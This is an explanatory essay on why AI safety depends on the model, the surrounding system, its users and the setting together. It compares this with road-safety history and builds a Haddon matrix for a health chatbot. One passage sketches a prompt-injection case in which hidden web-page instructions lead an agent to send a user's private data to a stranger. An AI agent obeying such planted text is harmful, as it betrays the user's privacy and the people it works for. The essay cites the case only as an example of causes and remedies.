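# Why the safe use of AI depends on the technology, the setting and the people together

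## What does it mean to say that safety does not lie in the model alone?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into a label. Developers test their models before release, but researchers who study accidents tend to think that these tests miss much of what determines whether anyone gets hurt, which depends on the technology, the setting and the people together. The usual comparison is with driving, where governments cut deaths by working on cars, streets and drivers at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, draws a similar lesson for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal.

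Suppose a hospital pharmacist and the parent of a feverish child ask the same model how much of a common medicine a small child can have. Both get the same correct answer, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The pharmacist has the child's weight in kilograms, checks the figure against the hospital's reference book and works out the volume. The parent, at two in the morning, remembers the child's weight as 26 pounds and multiplies by 26 without converting to kilograms. The resulting dose is 2.2 times too high, even though the model's answer was correct.

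### The terms

The pharmacist and the parent use the model only through an AI system, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes the same distinction, stating that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that this distinction matters in law because the Act seeks to put different duties on providers of models and providers of systems. It also matters for safety, because a box on the screen asking "pounds or kilograms?" is part of the system and could have prevented the overdose without any change to the model.

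A deployment is broader still. It is an AI system used by particular people, for a purpose, in a particular setting. The hospital pharmacy and the kitchen are two deployments of the same model.

A hazard is a state of affairs that can lead to harm if other conditions are also present. Harm is actual injury or loss to people, so a wrong sentence on a screen is only a bad output until someone suffers because of it. The machine-safety standard ISO 12100, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies to robots, puts a "hazardous situation" between hazard and harm, in which a person is exposed to the hazard. For example, a hot surface is a hazard, someone standing within reach of it is in a hazardous situation, and a burn is the harm. For the parent, the hazard is a dose per kilogram in a household that weighs its children in pounds,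 and the hazardous situation begins when the parent picks up the measuring spoon.

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio and colleagues use this definition, as does the AI Act. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, so any accurate estimate of risk must account for the people and places involved.

Those facts fall into three groups. Technical factors are properties of the model and the AI system, such as error rates, safeguards and interface design. Human factors are what users, supervisors and affected people know, attend to, expect and do. Environmental factors make up the setting, which includes the organisation, its procedures and the rules it works under, as well as the physical surroundings and connected equipment. For example, a hospital's lighting is an environmental factor, and so is its rule that a second pharmacist must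 sign for every child's dose.

The borders between the groups are conventions. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) study agents, AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account. They count those tools as part of the context, whereas the definition above puts them inside the AI system. They concede that the line can blur and advise classifying a factor wherever it best points to a remedy. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends a user's private data to a stranger. Weak screening of inputs is a cause inside the system, and the malicious page is a cause outside it. Engineers can improve the screening and block the page.

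### When factors interact

Two factors interact when the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pharmacist and the parent again use a model that sometimes gets the dose wrong. An older model gives a wrong dose in 1,000 of every 100,000 answers, and a newer one in 400. The pharmacist catches 95% of the wrong answers from either. The older model's clumsy writing makes the parent suspicious enough to read the label on the bottle, so the parent catches half of its mistakes. The newer model writes so well that the parent catches only a tenth. Assume that every uncaught mistake injures a child.

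| Injuries per 100,000 answers | Older model | Newer model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist reads the answer | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| Parent reads the answer | 500 | 360 | 28% |

The newer model makes 60% fewer errors whoever is reading. The pharmacist's patients get the whole of that improvement and the parents' children get less than half of it. Had the parents gone on checking as before, the newer model would have left 200 injuries among their children. The other 160 come from the change in the parents' behaviour. A test of the models alone would find 1,000 errors and 400 errors, both correct, and nobody could work out the bottom row from them. (In absolute numbers the parents still gain more, 140 injuries avoided against 30, so they might well be the right people to give the newer model to first.)

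Interaction also makes it hard to divide the blame. Of the 500 injuries in the lower left cell, replacing the parent with a pharmacist would prevent 450 (90%), and a flawless model would prevent all 500 (100%). These shares add up to 190%, so no single fraction of the harm "comes from the model". This matters when interpreting statistics on real incidents.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that safety does not lie in the model alone may mean any of the following:

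- (a) A good model is necessary for safety but not sufficient.
- (b) Nobody can estimate risk except for a stated use, user and setting.
- (c) Safety is not a property of models at all.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. A few well-documented accidents can show that a good model is not sufficient for safety. Testing claim (b) requires comparisons that keep the model the same while changing the user or the setting. Claim (c) is partly about what the word "safety" should mean, which no experiment will settle. Later sections test all of these claims, but some of the evidence is simple enough to present now.

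The best-known collection of cases showing that a good model is not enough is a small one, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024). It sets real failures beside a list of technical safety problems that Amodei and colleagues drew up in 2016. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's managers could check whether their test drivers were watching the road but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed to the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did not, and the Board named over-reliance on automation among the causes. The M. D. Anderson Cancer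 Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool for recommending cancer treatments, then shut it down before it reached a patient. No physician had been confident enough to use it. Privacy law had kept the tool from using patient records, so it worked from official guidelines and journal articles.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the reported causes of such failures are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction" and lie in how systems, users and other affected people interacted. This is a broad conclusion to draw from a handful of hand-picked cases (the remaining one is a privacy suit against Netflix), all from 2020 or before. Both crashes also began with a technical failure, since a car that had recognised the pedestrian or the truck could have braked. Raji and Dobbe answer that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public, where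 failures were to be expected and the precautions around them mattered most. Even so, the cases support a narrower finding than the quotation suggests, which is that investigators seldom attribute these failures to technical malfunction alone.

Larger collections of incidents support the same conclusion. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents and recorded every kind of failure that contributed. They found 301 failures in use, 118 in development and evaluation, 112 in design and 9 in release. Malicious use accounted for 198 of the 301. They concluded that when false AI-generated material appeared in court, the harm required both a model that made it up and a person who did not check it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned one main cause to each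 of 1,331 incidents involving children. They attributed 779 to how people and institutions deployed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's own behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data.

These counts need careful reading. The coders in the study by Jiao and colleagues agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and the researchers call those results provisional. Press reports generally lack technical detail, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, so flaws in a model may go unrecorded while sensational misuse makes the news. It is also hard to assign a single main cause when factors interact. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classify the case as a technical failure, but they trace its severity to the school's procedure, which had no step for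 a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response. The incident records show that a sound model does not guarantee a safe outcome, but they cannot show how much of the harm a better model would prevent.

The other half of (a), that a good model is *necessary* for safety, is open to doubt. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that even a very bad neural network is safe if somebody throws away all its outputs. More realistically, an outer control with a veto over dangerous actions can make a poor model harmless. How good a model has to be depends on how much the people and equipment around it rely on its output.

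Claim (b) has wide support among researchers. In February 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought specialists in control systems, formal verification and machine learning together at the University of Pennsylvania. They defined safety in different ways. Some defined it by states that a system must never enter (a drone must not hit the ceiling), others by resistance to attack, and others by how well the people around a system can understand what it will do. But the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), records a consensus that safety and the degree of harm depend on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of someone who needs assistance. One bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that share a software fault. This consensus is expert judgement, supported by examples. Participants did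 not think it excused designers, and they also wanted systems that do no harm however their users behave.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much the safety of advice depends on who receives it. They collected advice on health and money from three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients, some comfortable and well supported, others poor, isolated or ill. Another model then scored the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a profile. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 ("safe"). With one, the score for the same answers fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable clients and held steady or rose slightly for the least vulnerable. Including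 as many as five facts about the client in the question, so that the model could adapt its advice, did not fully close the gap. No real person acted on the advice and a model did the scoring, so the size of the drop means little, but the drop occurred for all three models and both subjects.

Engineers and regulators already work roughly as (b) recommends. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety assurance always begins by defining the boundaries of the system and its context, and only then identifies hazards. This matters especially for AI because, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), prompts, connected tools and users' routines shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from them. The AI Act also ties many of its rules to the application. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator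 Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the rules get stricter as the risk of the application rises, and lists customer-service chatbots among the uses with few or no obligations.

(c) does not follow from (b). How well a sunscreen protects depends on the skin and the sun, but one sunscreen can still protect better than another on everybody. Similarly, one model might be safer than another in every deployment anyone has thought of, even if the risk differs in each.

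Defenders of (c) make a stronger claim. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes it from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as an emergent property that belongs to the whole arrangement and never to a single component, much as stability belongs to an arch and not to any one of its stones. On this view, training a model to stay within the limits its makers drew is a matter of security, which can contribute to safety but cannot establish it.

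The field commonly uses the word more loosely. Bengio and colleagues define safety as the property of an AI system being unlikely to cause harm, which applies the word to the technology but not to the people around it. Some improvements to a model also seem to lower the risk almost wherever people use it, which is why researchers still dispute whether safety is a property of the model. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what a regulator would certify. If (b) is right and not (c), a regulator could certify a model as safe for a stated use, by stated users, in a stated setting, whereas if (c) is right, the regulator would have to certify the deployment.

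## How is risk on the roads managed from several directions?

Road-safety officials have had a similar dispute about whether a crash is the driver's fault or results from the driver, car and road together. Most of them at first blamed the driver.

### From blaming drivers to redesigning cars

Julian Harvey introduced the "three E's" of accident prevention (engineering, education and enforcement) in 1923, according to *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* by Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues. Education and enforcement both aimed at the driver, and engineering mostly meant the road. *The paradigm shift to Safe System*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), describes how this worked in richer countries in the 1950s and 1960s. Governments wrote rules and penalties, ran publicity campaigns and waited for behaviour to change. They reasoned that human error contributed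 most to crashes, so better-behaved road users would solve the problem.

The American lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this reasoning. In *The Safe Car You Can't Buy*, Nader (1959) listed doors that flew open on impact, sharp-edged mirrors and pointed knobs on the instrument panel, and argued that erratic driving "will always be characteristic of the traffic scene". If so, cars should be built to protect people when they crash. In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Nader added that the car industry had promoted the three E's to keep attention off its products. According to The Common Reader's *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*, he calculated that about $166 went into safety research for every road death, compared with $53,000 for every death in aviation.

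Parts of the book have not held up. Its most famous target was the Chevrolet Corvair, but in government tests in 1971, the 1963 model handled about as well as comparable cars. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) warns historians against judging one era of traffic safety by the standards of another, and there was progress during the decades of the three E's. US deaths per 100 million miles travelled fell from 17.9 in 1925 to 5.5 in 1965, but the number of deaths kept climbing because people were driving so much more. In 1966, after hearings that the book helped bring about, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. The physician William Haddon became the first head of the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

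### The Haddon matrix

Haddon's approach started with Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War who survived a serious crash and wondered why other men died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had fallen between 50 and 150 feet and lived. A fall of 150 feet ends at roughly 100 km/h. If a body can survive that, it can survive most car crashes, as long as something slows it down gently enough.

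In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon described crash injuries in the terms used for infectious disease. The car carries the agent of injury, mechanical energy, much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite. Officials can then look for the easiest point to interrupt the process, which may have little to do with how it began. Haddon compared this with polio, where vaccinating children works better than telling them to keep out of swimming pools.

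Haddon's *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written in the late 1960s, divided the problem into what happens before, during and after a crash. Haddon crossed these phases with the person, the vehicle and the surroundings to make a grid known as the Haddon matrix. Most of the measures below come from Haddon's paper or from a World Health Organization version of the matrix, reproduced in Honorato's *From Road Traffic to Road Safety* (2025).

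| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the crash** | Police test drivers for alcohol | Standards for brakes and lights | Speed limits and better junctions |
| **During the crash** | Occupants wear their seat belts | Steering column that collapses instead of spearing the driver | Roadside poles that break away, and guard rails |
| **After the crash** | Bystanders know first aid | Fuel tank that does not spill and catch fire | Trained ambulance crews and trauma centres |

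The grid is useful mostly for showing which cells are empty. In the 1960s, nearly all the cells for the period after a crash were empty. Haddon cited a survey of 133 American cities and towns in which 76% of respondents knew of no training in how to get an injured person out of a wreck. The first two US trauma centres opened in 1966.

Haddon did not treat all the cells as equal. A seat belt is an "active" measure, because it works only if somebody fastens it. A collapsing steering column is "passive" and protects a driver who has never heard of it. Haddon thought that passive measures deserved priority, on the strength of long experience in public health. Murray, Watson and colleagues, in *Applying the Haddon Matrix in the context of work-related road safety*, mention the criticism that this preference may have delayed seat-belt laws while reformers held out for air bags. New York passed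 the first such law in the United States only in 1984. The criticism has something to it. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* gives the agency's estimate that belts saved more than 330,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, whereas NHTSA credits frontal air bags with just over 50,000. (Air bags came into wide use only around 1987, so the comparison flatters belts somewhat.)

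### Speed and energy

The energy that a crash has to get rid of is the car's kinetic energy,

E = ½mv²

where m is the car's mass and v its speed. Because the speed is squared, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h leaves (30/50)² = 0.36 of the energy and removes the other 64%. For a car of 1,500 kg, that is a drop from about 145 to 52 kilojoules. In terms of falling, 50 km/h corresponds to a drop of nearly 10 metres and 30 km/h to one of about 3.5.

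How severely the energy injures someone depends on the distance over which the body stops. The average force equals the energy divided by that distance. An occupant who stops over 50 centimetres, held by a belt while the front of the car crumples, therefore feels a tenth of the force felt by one who stops over 5 centimetres against the dashboard. Pedestrians have no belt or crumple zone, so for them the speed of the car matters most.

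Brian Tefft, in a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, used US crashes from the 1990s to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to die when a car strikes at a given speed:

| Speed at impact | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| 37 km/h | 10% |
| 51 km/h | 25% |
| 68 km/h | 50% |
| 80 km/h | 75% |
| 93 km/h | 90% |

These are averages, and older people die at lower speeds. Road-safety campaigns have often quoted a much higher risk of death, around 80% at 50 km/h. Such figures came from samples with too many fatal crashes, because police and hospitals record deaths more reliably than minor injuries.

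Slower cars also hit fewer people. Suppose a child steps into the road 14 metres ahead, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops after about 13 metres, just short of the child. From 50 km/h, it travels nearly 14 metres before the driver brakes, and it hits the child at almost full speed.

When traffic slows, deaths fall by a larger proportion than its kinetic energy does. Honorato cites an estimate by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik that a 10% reduction in speed leads to 37.8% fewer deaths, which is consistent with deaths varying with speed to the power of 4.5 (0.9 to the power of 4.5 is 0.622). Honorato applies the figure to speed limits, but Elvik's model concerns the average speed of traffic. Drivers usually slow down by much less than the change in the limit, so a 10% lower limit alone would reduce deaths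 by much less than 37.8%.

### Vision Zero and the Safe System

In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. The Netherlands had been developing a similar policy, Sustainable Safety. Both policies base road design and speed limits on the amount of energy a human body can withstand. In 1999 Claes Tingvall, one of the architects of Vision Zero, and Narelle Haworth proposed a limit of 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other from the side, as at ordinary junctions, and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. Speeds of 100 km/h and above are acceptable only on roads whose layout prevents both side and head-on collisions. These limits do not depend on everybody paying attention. Under this approach, a government that wants faster traffic on a country road must first put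 a barrier down the middle.

The general version of this approach is called the Safe System. PIARC's guide says the Safe System goes further than earlier programmes for safer cars, roads and users by also dealing with the connections between them. For instance, a guard rail has to suit the height and weight of the cars that hit it.

Vision Zero also changes who is responsible for safety. According to Lie and Tingvall, in *ISO 39001 Road Traffic Safety Management System, Performance Recording, and Reporting*, it gives the key role to "system designers and providers", such as road authorities and car makers. Drivers still have to obey the rules, but when they predictably fail to, the designers have to act. Under the three E's, the usual response was another campaign or a stiffer fine.

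### What single measures achieve

Researchers have tested many of the measures in the matrix one at a time, with designs of very different strength.

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is among the safety changes to cars with the strongest evidence. In 2010 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared the crash records of models that had it as standard with those of earlier versions of the same models without it. The risk of involvement in a fatal crash was about a third lower with it, and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash was about half as high. Comparing versions of the same model removes most, but not all, of the differences between people who buy different cars.

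Roundabouts have some of the largest effects on road safety. Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues (2001) studied 23 American junctions before and after engineers replaced stop signs or traffic lights with a roundabout. Towns tend to rebuild a junction after an unusually bad few years, and crashes would then fall somewhat even if nobody touched it. The researchers corrected for this by using the record of similar junctions to estimate how many crashes to expect at each one. They still found 40% fewer crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. Drivers still make mistakes at a roundabout, but they do so at low speed, and the cars meet at a shallow angle.

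Further education for licensed drivers is the weakest of these measures, although it has been tested with the strongest study design. Katharine Ker and colleagues (2005) pooled 24 randomised trials covering more than 300,000 drivers. Those who received further education had 2% fewer crashes, a result statistically consistent with no effect. Reviews of police checkpoints for drunk driving report about a fifth fewer alcohol-related crashes. The checkpoint studies are mostly before-and-after comparisons, a weaker design, but the difference between the two results is large enough to suggest that drivers respond more to the chance of being stopped than to another lesson.

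*Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* repeats an estimate that seat-belt laws save 10,000 lives a year in the United States by increasing belt use. American states passed these laws at different times, which allowed Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) to separate the effect of the laws from other changes. They found that the laws save lives, but significantly fewer than the government's method implied, and that the laws work better when police may stop a car for an unfastened belt alone.

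One cannot rank these measures by their percentages, because the 80% figure applies to injury crashes at a few rebuilt junctions, while the one-third figure applies to all fatal crashes, wherever the car is driven.

### The 94% statistic

Rebuilding a junction can prevent most of the injuries there, which seems odd if drivers cause nearly all crashes, as people often say. People who say this usually cite a number. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) recounts that the US transport secretary, Elaine Chao, cited 94% on television in January 2018. According to Automotive Fleet, a section of NHTSA's website on the promise of automated vehicles stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error".

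The number comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes that NHTSA's investigators visited between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable or nearly so. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the surroundings in 2%, and it was unknown in the rest. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2018) explains that the critical reason is "often the last failure in the causal chain" and should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

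When a driver misjudges a gap and pulls out in front of a fast car, the critical reason is the driver's decision, even if the junction had a poor view, a speed limit of 90 km/h and a long record of the same mistake. The investigators named road design as the critical reason in about 1,000 of an estimated 2,189,000 crashes nationwide, or one in 2,000. This is compatible with Persaud and colleagues' finding that roundabouts would have helped, because the survey recorded only the last thing that went wrong before each crash. As in the earlier example of the pharmacist and the parent, the shares of harm that different changes would prevent can add up to far more than 100%.

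The survey was also poorly placed to find faults in cars. Investigators did not take vehicles apart or inspect them in detail, so they mostly recorded what they could see from outside, such as worn tyres. This has not stopped people from using the 2% as a measure of what cars contribute. One resident of Maine sent the NHTSA summary to the state legislature as a reason to abolish vehicle inspections. Haddon had answered this argument more than fifty years earlier, pointing out that death rates tended to fall where states introduced inspections, although accident reports rarely blamed the vehicle. (That was a correlation, and states that inspect cars may differ in other ways.)

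In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, called the 94% claim misleading and asked the transport department to drop it, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. A NASA (2023) notice for a talk by Homendy gives the Board's view, taken from Nancy Leveson, that when people make errors, the system around them needs redesigning.

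That view goes a little too far in the other direction. Inattention and other failures to notice something accounted for 41% of the driver-related reasons in the survey, and bad decisions such as speeding for 33%. People who drive more carefully do crash less. But the 94% figure doesn't show that removing the driver would remove 94% of crashes, as advocates of driverless cars tend to suggest. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues that automation also moves human error from driving to writing the software.

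### How much each direction contributed

Between 1960 and 2012, the death rate of people in cars and light trucks in the United States fell by 81%. Safety+Health reports that NHTSA credits the fall to vehicle technology, safer roads, laws and programmes against dangerous driving, and better and faster medical care.

NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than the average vehicle of the late 1950s. If only vehicles had changed, the death rate would have fallen to 44% of its old level. It fell to 19%, so everything else together must have cut the rate by about a further 57% (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19). By this rough calculation, vehicles account for about half of the improvement, and roads, laws, driving habits and medicine together account for the other half.

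This division probably credits vehicles with too much. According to NHTSA (2015), vehicle technology saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012, by which time 86% of people on the road were wearing belts. Belts account for more than half of the 613,501 lives that the agency estimates technology saved over the whole period. A manufacturer has to install a belt and a person has to fasten it, and many people began fastening theirs when a law required it, so one could just as well count those lives under "laws" as under "vehicles".

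The total is also an estimate. NHTSA starts with the deaths that occurred and uses its figures for how well each technology works to calculate how many people would have died without any of the technologies. If the effectiveness figures are too high, as Cohen and Einav suspected for belts, so is the total. NHTSA has since estimated that federal vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, using the same kind of hypothetical comparison.

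Whole policies are harder to judge than single technologies. Murray and colleagues cite Mooren and Grzebieta's complaint that it is very hard to evaluate several measures that start at the same time. Sweden, for example, had 1,307 road deaths in 1970, 541 in 1997, when it adopted Vision Zero, and 229 in 2023. Deaths fell by 59% in the 27 years before the policy and by 58% in the 26 years after it. Vision Zero may have kept up a pace that would otherwise have slowed, since the easy gains come first, or deaths may have continued to fall at much the same rate without it. We can't tell which from the totals, so the case for the policy depends more on studies of the particular things it led Sweden to build.

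### Risk compensation

All of these estimates could mislead if people respond to safer cars by driving worse. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that they do. Peltzman reasoned that drivers weigh safety against getting somewhere quickly, so a car that makes crashes less deadly gives them less reason to drive slowly. In American data from after the first federal standards, Peltzman found fewer occupant deaths than expected, but more pedestrian deaths and more crashes overall, and concluded that the standards had not reduced total deaths.

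The most direct evidence that drivers may respond to safer cars by taking more risks comes from taxis in Munich. For several years in the 1980s, part of a fleet had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and the rest had ordinary brakes. The two groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers who rode along without telling the drivers their purpose found that those with anti-lock brakes drove somewhat more aggressively. Those drivers had apparently used the better brakes to get there faster.

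Seat belts, by contrast, do not appear to make drivers take more risks. If they did, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise when a state's belt use goes up. Cohen and Einav looked for such a rise and found no significant increase. Stability control, which like anti-lock braking helps a driver keep control, was associated with a large drop in fatal crashes in Farmer's study.

One plausible explanation for the difference is that drivers take more risks in response to a safety gain only if they notice it. A taxi driver feels anti-lock brakes working every week, but stability control rarely intervenes and a collapsing steering column does nothing until a crash. Compensation would then be a real problem for some measures and negligible for others, which fits the long-run record better than Peltzman's conclusion does. If drivers had compensated completely, the occupants' death rate would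 have been unlikely to fall by 81%. But that rate excludes people outside the car, whom Peltzman expected to be harmed, so pedestrian deaths need separate attention whenever cars get safer for those inside.

### From policy to practice

A more common complaint about the Safe System is that governments adopt the name without doing what it requires. The United States made it national strategy in January 2022, with zero deaths as the goal, and NTSB (2022) welcomed this as a "bold paradigm shift". Three years later, Litman (2025), in *Old Versus New Traffic Safety Paradigms*, described American programmes as failing and noted that casualty rates had recently risen after falling for most of the twentieth century. Three years is not long to rebuild a road network, so this is weak evidence against the approach, though it is better evidence that a strategy document does little by itself.

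Progress in Europe has been steadier but slow. Road deaths in the European Union's 27 countries fell by 22% between 2012 and 2022, to 20,678. The Union aims to halve them within the current decade. Honorato argues that Brazil and other low- and middle-income countries have barely moved beyond the era of the three E's. They still concentrate on the individual driver, and often have no lead agency with the money and authority to coordinate anything else.

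Even a formal certificate does not guarantee that an organisation has made the roads safer. ISO 39001 is an international standard for organisations that want to manage their effect on road safety, such as haulage firms and city authorities. It requires them to set targets, measure things like speeding and seat-belt use, and investigate serious crashes. Lie and Tingvall, who support the standard, concede that each organisation chooses how ambitious to be and that auditors do not check this choice. A haulage company could set an easy target, document everything correctly and be certified even if its lorries still hurt people at the same rate as before.

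## How far does the comparison with driving carry over to AI?

Writers on AI have used the history of road safety to support different policies. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) argues for regulation, recounting how car makers called each safety rule premature and how deaths fell after governments changed the rules. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for tax credits and prizes instead, pointing out that Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required belts in new cars. Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, wants an AI counterpart to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose published crash tests put pressure on car makers. The R Street Institute, in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, takes from driverless cars the lesson that real-world results should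 guide the rules rather than "speculative fears".

These writers even disagree on whether car buyers care about safety. Arbel thinks Volvo's success shows that they do, while *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* says they look mostly at price, fuel economy and styling. Since the analogy supports all four policies, it can't be used to choose between them. It may still help us decide where to look for the causes of harm and for ways to prevent it.

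### What the comparison is for

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs apply Nader's critique to the scores that developers use to judge models. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a patient with a disease) above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe at any score, and that a higher score can make things worse, as when more accurate classification makes surveillance more effective.

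Borrowing from Nader is awkward because he wanted people to look at the product, while Kroll and colleagues want them to look beyond it, at organisations, incentives and users. A chatbot company could use their argument to claim that its model is fine and its users are to blame, much as car makers once blamed drivers.

Kroll and colleagues object when an organisation makes a nurse responsible for checking a medical chatbot, then blames the nurse for failing to notice a medicine that the patient should not have. They compare this with early factory owners and machine designers blaming workers for injuries caused by the machines. In their view, the developer keeps its share of the responsibility even when others are also responsible.

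Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger wrote the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when the government was recruiting technical experts to assess advanced models. They argue that engineers alone cannot design a safe car, because somebody also has to know how bodies are injured, how drivers behave and what people will give up for safety. Their example is the crash-test dummy modelled on an average man, which they blame for "vastly higher" death rates among women, though they give no figure. The example supports their point about expertise, but the remedy is still to test with other dummies and change the car, which is technical work. Wider knowledge often improves safety in this way, by improving the product.

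In *Rethinking AI Safety*, Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025) think that writers on AI draw too much on seat belts and car laws. They offer three other examples from road history: the Pan-American Highway, the Green Book, and La Virgen del Carmen, a patron saint of transport workers. The Green Book was a guide for Black motorists in the segregated United States, listing places that would serve them. A driver who could not safely stop for the night faced a danger that crash tests don't measure, and other Black travellers knew far more about it than car designers did. Becerra Sandoval and Jing conclude that people who live with danger know things that designers don't, and need their own tools when official measures fall short.

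The road-safety researchers May, Tranter and Warn make a similar complaint about their own field in *Towards a holistic framework for road safety in Australia*, criticising programmes that favour technical fixes and leave the "culture of speed" alone. The parent from the earlier dosing example could have told a developer that many households weigh their children in pounds. But three historical sketches cannot show how much harm such knowledge prevents. Becerra Sandoval and Jing also call safety a "felt and lived practice" more than a measurable fact, but people can feel safe when they are not. The Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes presumably felt safer, but they did not have fewer accidents.

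One popular version of the comparison fits the road record badly. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, write that cars only became truly safe when society also insisted on training drivers, and they want skilled users of AI for the same reason. In the randomised trials that Ker and colleagues pooled, further education for licensed drivers had little or no effect on crashes. (Those drivers already knew the basics, so the trials do not show that a beginner needs no lessons.)

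### A Haddon matrix for a health chatbot

Haddon's grid of phases and factors has uses outside car design. *Mobile applications for road traffic health and safety*, for example, uses it to sort phone apps. A grid for a health chatbot is easiest to fill in with a particular harm in mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a case in which a chatbot advised eating sodium bromide instead of table salt. Bromide builds up in the body over weeks and can cause confusion and hallucinations.

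The table gives one or two measures for each cell, with the party that controls them in brackets. It assumes that the model's developer also runs the chatbot.

| | User | AI system | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the answer** | Knows that chatbots get medical facts wrong (developer in part) | Clinicians test the model's answers to health questions (developer) | Clinics and helplines give people somewhere else to ask (others) |
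| **During: the answer appears and the user acts on it** | Asks a pharmacist before changing anything (developer in part) | A filter blocks advice to swallow toxic substances (developer) | Chemical suppliers ask what the buyer wants the bromide for (others) |
| **After the harm begins** | Stops, and tells a doctor where the advice came from (others) | Staff search the records for similar answers, correct the fault and warn the people affected (developer) | Doctors ask about chatbot advice, and a regulator collects their reports (others) |

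The developer controls three of the nine cells and can influence two more by explaining what the chatbot gets wrong and prompting people to check. If a clinic builds its own chatbot on the same model, the developer loses control of part of the middle column, because the clinic chooses the filters and keeps the records.

The AI column could account for more than a third of the safety, even though it fills only three of the nine cells. Vehicles also fill one column of three, and by the rough calculation for American roads they account for about half of the fall in occupants' death rate since 1960. The measures in the AI column are also mostly passive, since a filter works whether or not the user thinks about chatbot errors, so Haddon would probably have started with them.

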